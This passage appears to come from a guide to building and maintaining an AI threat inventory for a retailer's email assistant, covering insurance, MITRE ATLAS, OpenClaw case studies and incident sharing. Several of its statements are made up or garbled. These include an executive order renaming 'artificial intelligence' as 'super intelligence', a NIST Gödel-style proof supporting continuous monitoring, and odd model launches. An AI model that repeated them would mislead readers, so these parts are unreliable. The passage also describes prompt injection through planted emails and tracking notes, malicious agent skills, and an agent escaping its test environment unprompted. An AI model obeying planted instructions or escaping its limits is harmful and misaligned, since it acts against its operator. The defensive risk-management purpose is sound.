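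The retailer can't use either overlay yet. NIST aimed to release a first public draft early in the US 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By October 2026, the project page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST recently renamed the project after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

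Waiting for the overlays would be a mistake, because the main controls for the email assistant already exist. SP 800-53 includes least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access their tasks require. The reply-only email tool applies this rule to a model.

### Can the retailer insure the rest?

Insurance is most attractive for a rare loss that would be hard to pay, such as the €250,000 loss from forwarded staff mail, but the retailer may not be able to buy it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material available in May 2026. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 pairings and discussed their disagreements.

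| Insurers' public position | Pairings | Share of pairings with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear, because the policy neither clearly covers nor excludes the threat | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The other 969 pairings had no public position. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they say that a study of actual contracts would find substantially less cover. They also had no data on claims. The 52.7% therefore doesn't mean that insurers cover half of all AI threats or would pay half of all claims.

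Cover varies widely between threats. Eight products advertised cover for disclosure of sensitive information and eight for false statements by a model, which is encouraging for the retailer because it is concerned about both. Attacks that run up a computing bill were mostly in the unclear group. No product expressly covered employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and several excluded it.

Leung and colleagues also examined Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out. No insurer expressly covered or excluded it, and many policies were unclear. They recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. The retailer's email assistant needs all three to do its job, so the retailer can only limit them, and an insurer may reasonably ask how much it has limited them before quoting a price.

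A failure at a major model supplier is even harder to insure because it could affect thousands of customers at once, and insurers depend on most customers not claiming at the same time. The study found no product that covered such a loss. Suppliers' own promises are also narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer customers some protection against intellectual property claims, but this wouldn't compensate the retailer for a week without its assistant.

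The insurance available is also a poor guide to which threats are common. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, the researchers found none caused by model drift, although seven products covered it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Companies seldom report drift, so the mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest.

The retailer can therefore transfer some of its risk, but it should send its insurer the scenario from the inventory and ask for a written answer. The question should describe a specific event, such as "Would you pay if a stranger's email made our assistant forward staff mail?", because "Are we covered for AI?" is too vague. If the insurer won't answer, the retailer has reason to assume it isn't covered.

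### The finished entries

Suppose the tester succeeds in getting staff mail forwarded, and the retailer raises its estimate for threat 4 to once every five years. Both controls now prevent more loss than they cost, so the directors increase the budget and pay for both. The risk register might then contain these entries, again with invented figures:

| Threat | Decision | What the retailer does | Owner | Remaining expected yearly loss |
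|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure of another customer's order | Reduce | Restricts the lookup to the verified sender's orders | Head of customer service | €4,000 |
| 2. False payment details | Avoid | Sends payment questions to staff and blocks bank details in automatic replies | Finance director | €1,500 |
| 4. Forwarding of staff mail | Reduce and transfer | Installs the reply-only tool and insures against large losses | Head of IT | €5,000 before insurance |
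| 7. Refund for a parcel wrongly reported lost | Accept | Keeps the €50 limit | Head of customer service | Up to €1,000 |

Some risk remains even where the retailer chose to avoid it, because planted text could still send a customer to a false payment page through a link. The figures in the last column are also averages, so if a stranger does obtain another customer's order, the retailer will still lose about €80,000 that year, not the €4,000 in the register.

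## How is an inventory kept current as attacks and uses multiply?

The furniture retailer's eight entries describe its email assistant as it was on the day the group drew the diagram. They can go out of date when somebody changes the assistant or attackers learn new methods. Public catalogues help the retailer keep up with new attacks, but only its own staff can track changes to the assistant.

### How fast ATLAS grows

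MITRE launched ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in June 2021. It then held 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 13 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). It had 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), and the May 2026 release had 101. MITRE therefore added 36 techniques in the first 51 months and 35 in the next eight, about six times the earlier rate.

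Some of this growth reflects changes in the technology. MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and 11 of them concern AI agents. But the count also depends on who contributes. MITRE developed the September additions with Zenity, which sells protection for agents. According to Cunningham and Dotter, a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A longer catalogue shows that people have documented more attacks, but the attacks themselves may have grown faster or slower than the catalogue.

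The published totals are also easy to misread. EC-Council, a training organisation, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. If so, the catalogue has grown by about half since the September 2025 release, which had 112 techniques and sub-techniques. Comparing 170 with that release's 66 techniques alone would wrongly suggest that the catalogue had more than doubled. EC-Council also describes the catalogue's 57 case studies as "real-world", although many record researchers' demonstrations.

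MITRE has shortened the wait for new entries. ATLAS had 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, at intervals of one to seven months. If the intervals are g₁, g₂ and so on, the average wait for an attack that becomes known at a random moment is

Σ gᵢ² / (2 Σ gᵢ)

which for those dates comes to about two months. By May 2026 MITRE had moved to monthly releases, and the same formula gives about two weeks. This leaves out the time MITRE needs to investigate an attack and write the entry.

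Other catalogues change more slowly:

| Catalogue | Pace of revision |
|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | Monthly |
| MITRE's ATT&CK, for attacks on ordinary computer systems | Twice a year |
| OWASP's list for language model applications | Editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Editions for 2023 (published January 2024) and 2025 (published March 2025), then a draft in November 2026 |

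NIST took 14 months to replace its first edition and another 20 months to publish a draft of the next. It reviews the literature, consults specialists and invites comments. The comment period for the current draft closes on 18 December 2026. This process produces a more carefully considered inventory than monthly updates would, but mistakes also stay in it longer. NIST has left the error in its 2025 index to be corrected in a future revision.

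### What the maturity grades measure

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded techniques in ATLAS by the evidence behind them. It calls this technique maturity.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in an authorised test or demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident |

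The ATLAS website now has a filter for these grades, so if time is short, the retailer could start with the attacks that criminals have already used.

The grades are much less informative about likelihood. MITRE's (2026) report on the agent OpenClaw treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", but a technique needs only one incident to get the top grade, so the grade doesn't distinguish one victim from a thousand. A technique can also remain "realized" after suppliers have fixed the products it worked on. Conversely, EchoLeak would count only as demonstrated because it had no known victim, yet while the flaw existed, an attacker could have exploited it by sending an email.

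The retailer can copy the grade into the evidence column of its own inventory, but shouldn't use it as an estimate of likelihood.

### OpenClaw, from incident to catalogue entry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer and connected accounts without constant supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons that other people write and share. In early 2026 researchers reported a series of serious weaknesses in it, and MITRE turned four of their findings into ATLAS case studies.

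| Date in 2026 | What the researchers found or demonstrated | ATLAS case study |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet. A researcher could read stored credentials and, by chatting with the agent, take full control of the isolated environment it ran in. | AML.CS0048 |
| 26 January | A skill on a public registry contained a hidden prompt that could make the agent run an attacker's code. | AML.CS0049 |
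| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. | AML.CS0050 |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page made the agent run a tool and then keep taking orders from a remote server. | AML.CS0051 |

MITRE published its investigation on 9 February, 15 days after the earliest case and six days after the latest. OWASP and NIST could not have included the same attacks in a regular edition until months later.

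MITRE could work quickly partly because much of the vocabulary already existed. The September 2025 update to ATLAS had added techniques for changing an agent's configuration, taking credentials from it and planting false material in its memory. Four months later, researchers were using several of these techniques against OpenClaw, though MITRE also counted seven other techniques as new.

The four case studies show what was possible but give little information about what criminals were doing. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team worked out which techniques "adversaries rely on", but the people in all four were researchers. Criminals may prefer more ordinary attacks than the novel or instructive ones that researchers choose.

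Criminals did use one of the routes. The security company Conscia describes a campaign that placed 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's registry, about 12% of the total, mostly to install software that steals data from Apple computers. Later scans found more than 800, or about 20%. MITRE graded the general technique, compromise through outside AI software, as realized.

Because the report was produced quickly, it lists the mitigations for three techniques, including changes to the agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". A company running OpenClaw in February could learn about these threats from the report but would have had to choose its own response to them, such as uninstalling the agent.

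The retailer's email assistant can't install skills, so malicious skills don't threaten it, but they do threaten the retailer if someone in marketing has put OpenClaw on a work laptop.

### What a revision breaks

OWASP numbers its categories by rank, so a number can change meaning when the list is revised. Suppose that in spring 2026 the retailer labelled threat 4, in which a hostile email makes the assistant forward staff mail, "OWASP 6", which then meant excessive agency. The August revision changed the meaning of eight of the ten numbers. Excessive agency became number three, and number six became unbounded consumption.

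Permanent identifiers avoid this problem. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues give prompt injection the same code, NISTAML.018, wherever it appears in the index. But NIST has renumbered the publication. The 2025 edition is AI 100-2, and the new draft is SP 2400-102, in which Vassilev and colleagues call the earlier series "historical". A contract that requires a supplier to address "the attacks in NIST AI 100-2" will soon refer to a superseded document.

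The names in an inventory also change. In September 2025 MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A program can update a simple renaming everywhere it occurs, but when a category is split, somebody has to decide which new category each item belongs in. The April release described in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A company with 200 detection rules filed under Defense Evasion would have had to reclassify each one, though most of the decisions would have been quick.

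These problems have led people who depend on catalogues to build tools to track changes. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a MITRE tool that flags every mapping affected by a new version of ATT&CK and shows changes to the technique's identifier, name, description or mitigations. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study that matches software flaws to attack techniques, uses MITRE's records of which entry replaced which to convert all its identifiers to one reference version.

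A mapping can overstate a product's coverage if nobody updates it. Gray Swan AI's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (February 2026) shows how well the security company's products cover ATLAS, but it uses a version with 66 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the total at 84 by November 2025. Gray Swan printed the version it used, so a careful buyer could notice the difference. A product that covered 55 techniques would score 83% against the older version, but 65% against the newer one if it covered none of the additions.

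### Pinning a version

Assessors usually pin the version, recording exactly which release an assessment used and keeping to it until someone decides to switch to another. MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History* lists past releases with their dates and keeps them available, so readers can look up what an old label meant.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, build a whole method around a pinned copy of ATLAS. An assessor scores 62 controls from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest), using evidence such as configuration files and scan results. People decide in advance which controls each ATLAS mitigation depends on. Some controls are mandatory and others are alternatives to each other, and the strength of the mitigation is

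min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

Suppose the retailer applies this to a mitigation that limits the assistant's tools. The mandatory controls are a narrow account, which scores 3, and a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt, which scores 1. The alternatives are human approval, which scores 2, and monitoring, which scores 0. The mitigation scores 1 overall, because human approval can't make up for a refund limit that a customer may get the model to ignore.

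The method then rates how feasible each attack technique is, also from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation for a technique scores 0, the technique is rated 3. If the weakest scores 1, as in the example, the technique is rated 2. Huang and colleagues proved with an automated solver that strengthening a control can never raise the rating, so nobody can look safer by removing a protection. They say that feasibility is not a probability and doesn't predict how often attacks will happen.

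Pinning the catalogue to one version makes it possible to tell why a rating changed. Huang and colleagues assessed fixed copies of five open-source AI projects, raised the same group of controls to full strength in each, and repeated the assessment. The combined risk score for KServe, one of the projects, fell from 198 to 184. Since nothing else had changed, including the catalogue, the improvement could only come from the controls. The worst rating didn't improve, because some attacks depended on controls outside the group.

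The retailer can use the same idea without the software. When a new version of ATLAS comes out, the retailer should reassess the unchanged assistant against it before recording any changes to the assistant. If the retailer did both at once, a manager who saw five more red entries than last quarter couldn't tell whether the assistant had become less safe or MITRE had published more techniques.

Huang and colleagues rebuild their rules automatically whenever the pinned version or another part of the configuration changes. People still have to decide which controls matter for each new technique, so adopting every monthly release would mean doing this every month. The retailer doesn't need to relabel its inventory that often. It could read new entries monthly and update its labels to a new version once or twice a year. At the recent rate of four or five new techniques a month, and ten minutes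 each, the reading would take less than an hour a month.

### Finding the AI that people already use

The email assistant is easy to keep track of because the retailer built it. Other AI can come into use without a project or a budget, for example when an employee installs an agent, a department pays for a transcription service by card, or a software supplier switches on a new feature.

Conscia reports that the security company Bitdefender found the AI agent OpenClaw running on company computers, and calls this a new form of "shadow AI" (AI that staff use without the employer's approval) with elevated system privileges. An agent on a work laptop may be able to open whatever the employee can open, whereas a private chatbot account can leak only what the employee gives it. Conscia also reports that more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations can be reached from the internet, many of them without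 a login.

Conscia sells security services, and its finding doesn't show what share of companies have the problem. But the finding is enough to justify a search, which takes little effort.

The retailer can look for AI in expense claims, login records, the software installed on work computers and its suppliers' release notes. It can also ask staff, who will answer more honestly if the purpose is to find them an approved tool than if a colleague who admitted using one promptly lost access to it.

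Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If one search finds a systems, another finds b, and m systems turn up in both, then an estimate of the total is

N ≈ a · b / m

An organization can use the overlap between two lists of its AI services to estimate how many are missing from both, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a retailer finds 12 AI services in expense claims and 15 through a staff questionnaire, with nine on both lists. It has found 18 different services, and the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20, so about two are still missing.

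The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a service more likely to appear on the other, which is doubtful here. Neither search will find a free tool that somebody uses on a personal phone and would rather not mention, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, if the two searches had only three services in common, the estimate would be 60, and the retailer would know that its list of systems was far from complete.

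For each system it finds, the retailer should record an owner, the model and supplier, the data the system can read, the actions it can take and the people who can write text that it reads. A transcription service that only writes notes of internal meetings may need two lines in the inventory. An agent that can read email and run programs needs to be treated the same way as the email assistant or removed.

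### Events that should reopen the list

Reviews are better tied to events, with each kind of event assigned to the person who will hear about it first. An annual review alone would be too slow. If the assistant gained a refund tool in February, it might be December before anyone considered how strangers could misuse it.

| Event | Example at the retailer | Who hears first | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
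| New tool | The assistant can now issue vouchers | Engineer | What could a stranger make the tool do? |
| New data source | It starts to read attachments | Engineer | Who can write to this source? |
| Model change | The supplier retires the current model | Supplier manager | Do the earlier test results still hold? |
| New catalogue entry | ATLAS adds a way to plant false memories in agents | Head of IT | Does the assistant have the part under attack? |
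| Incident or near miss | A customer receives somebody else's invoice | Customer service | Was this threat listed, and did the control work? |
| Jump in attackers' abilities | A new model makes skilled attacks cheap | Head of IT | Which entries seem unlikely only because they take rare skill? |

The engineer can build the first two checks into the normal release process. If the approval form for a new tool includes questions about who could influence it and what it could damage, the review happens before customers can use the tool. A month later, reviewers would have to find the same problems in a working system that people had started to rely on.

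Changing the model can matter even if the retailer's own software stays the same. In the public contest on indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. If the retailer switched between these two models, the wording of threats 1 to 4 would stay the same, but their estimated frequencies would be useless until someone repeated the tests.

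Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the retailer could send the same 50 test emails, some ordinary and some hostile, to a copy of the assistant every week. If the answers suddenly changed, the retailer would have reason to ask the supplier why. Small changes mean less, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

NIST also favours continuous monitoring and updating over a single assessment, and in June it announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving AI security to this approach (NIST, 2026). The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The retailer also has practical reasons to monitor and update continuously, since its tools, files and supplier all change.

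The inventory still needs a scheduled review, perhaps twice a year, to catch changes that nobody noticed. A product manager may have opened the shared folder to a new manufacturer without thinking of this as a new data source. Checking whether each line of the old diagram is still true would probably reveal it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Attackers' abilities usually improve too gradually to justify a special review, but April 2026 was an exception. Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

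A developer's description of its own model is weak evidence by itself, because an alarming ability also makes the model look impressive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined the public evidence about one model, Mythos, for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

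That distinction tells the retailer which entries to look at again. Finding a flaw means discovering a weakness that nobody knew about. Exploiting one means turning a weakness into a working attack, and the weakness may be one that the supplier has already announced and fixed. Better exploitation therefore hurts companies that are slow to install fixes. For each announced flaw, the number of days a company is exposed is roughly

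max(0, days to install the fix − days until attackers can exploit the flaw)

Suppose the retailer installs fixes after 30 days and attackers used to need 45 days to exploit a flaw, so the retailer was narrowly safe. If a better model cuts the attackers' time to ten days, the retailer is exposed for 20 days with each such flaw, even though its own systems have not changed. It should install fixes sooner, starting with the software that connects the assistant to the internet and to customers' orders.

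Most of the other threats to the assistant barely change. For example, a courier who hides an instruction in a tracking note needs access to the notes and a plausible sentence, which the courier could write without any help. Raising every rating in the register because of one announcement would make it hard to see which entries deserved a new rating.

A company also shouldn't wait for the evidence to settle, because the warning may be short. On 9 June, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. A retailer that started to speed up its fixes only after reading a careful outside review would have lost most of those two months. The seven-month estimate also implies that models would have reached the same level by about November on the earlier trend, so the retailer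 would have needed faster fixes even without Mythos, which made the need urgent.

### What organisations tell each other

The retailer sees only the attacks on itself. Many security staff exchange information about attackers and their methods, called threat intelligence, with other companies in their industry. The arrangements for sharing information about attacks on AI are newer and less extensive.

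MITRE invites companies to submit case studies to ATLAS and to report incidents to a separate sharing database. A useful report from the retailer would describe how the hostile text got in, what else was in the model's context, which tool ran and whether any safeguard was in place, none of which requires naming a customer. Another shop with a similar assistant could check for the same weakness the next day.

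Model suppliers can collect evidence of misuse that a customer such as the retailer can't. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports on a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic used these cases to examine how well the security community's existing frameworks describe attacks made with AI. The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models, so it excludes attackers who avoided detection or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Because it concerns attacks that use AI, it helps the retailer estimate what attackers can do but provides little information about which assistants they are targeting.

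US agencies have begun to set out what developers should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

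These practices leave a gap around prompt injection that matters to the retailer. The document defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that breaks out of its test environment unprompted would qualify, but an assistant that redirects a table because of a planted tracking note would not, since an attacker directed the action. The narrow definition is defensible because the two need different investigations. However, a sharing scheme built on it would miss prompt injection, the attack that most companies with an assistant need to hear about.

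The other obstacle is that the company reporting an incident bears the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Reports that pass through an intermediary and omit the victim's name reduce the embarrassment, but they also make it harder for readers to judge how much to trust a report or to notice that two reports describe the same event.

### Removing entries

A list that only grows becomes hard to use. If 50 of the 80 entries in the retailer's inventory no longer applied, a new engineer would probably skim it.

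The October release notes in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) distinguish three ways to retire an entry. A revoked entry has been replaced by another, a deprecated entry has gone out of use without a replacement, and a deleted entry has been removed from the data altogether. The same release restored a deprecated technique for delivering malicious apps to phones, which had last appeared in version 11, nine major versions earlier. MITRE could restore it easily because it had kept the record.

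The retailer can follow the same practice. If it merges two entries about forwarded mail, the old number should point to the new one, since the old number may still appear in a contract or an insurer's letter. If it disconnects the refund tool, it can mark the related threats as retired, with the date, the reason and the condition that would bring them back ("the assistant can issue refunds again"). Before retiring them, somebody should check that the tool's access key no longer works, because an attacker could still use a working key to take money.

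An entry should stay in the inventory until the entry point or the asset is gone. A year without an incident isn't a good reason to remove it, because the retailer may have been lucky or may not have noticed one. A successful control isn't a good reason either. Once the order lookup returns only the sender's own orders, threat 1 becomes much less likely, but the entry still explains why the restriction exists. Without the entry, an engineer who found the restriction inconvenient might remove it.

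### Fast updates or well-evidenced ones?

MITRE's OpenClaw report came out within days but lacked some remedies. NIST's taxonomy takes more than a year to appear, but it includes definitions that lawyers and standards bodies can cite. A company that followed only the fast sources could spend its time on attacks that never occur outside the laboratory, while one that followed only the slow sources would have read about agents long after it started using them.

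The hurry may also be misplaced. In an abstract on MITRE ATT&CK's page for its 2025 conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary calls the "ever-evolving threat landscape" a cliché and writes that attackers have largely used the same small set of techniques for years, while the names of the threats change. The theft from Binance, which involved a fake job interview, fits this pattern well.

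Donohue describes attacks on computer systems in general, where the main products have existed for decades. Agents that read strangers' mail and issue refunds are new, so their attackers have had less time to settle into habits. The general catalogue, ATT&CK, is also changing to include these agents. Its October version added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Donohue's point still partly applies to the retailer's inventory. If an entry names the route and the loss, most new techniques will be new ways of carrying out a threat the retailer has already listed, and will need only a note.

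The retailer can also require less evidence for adding an entry, which is cheap, than for buying a control. Suppose a review of a newly reported attack costs €200 in staff time, there is a 2% chance that the attack works on the assistant, and finding out in time would save €20,000. The review saves €400 on average, more than it costs, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify it. A control that costs €8,000 a year would lose money at the same odds and the same saving, so the retailer would want to see the attack succeed on a copy of its own assistant before buying the control.

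Some controls cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so they can also go ahead on limited evidence. When the reports about OpenClaw appeared, a company could have blocked the program on work computers that morning and allowed it again later if the reports proved exaggerated. The block would only have annoyed a few employees.

The retailer should mark these entries as provisional and give each a date by which someone must confirm, change or retire it. Without that date, a rumour from February could still be in the inventory years later, when nobody knows who added it or why.
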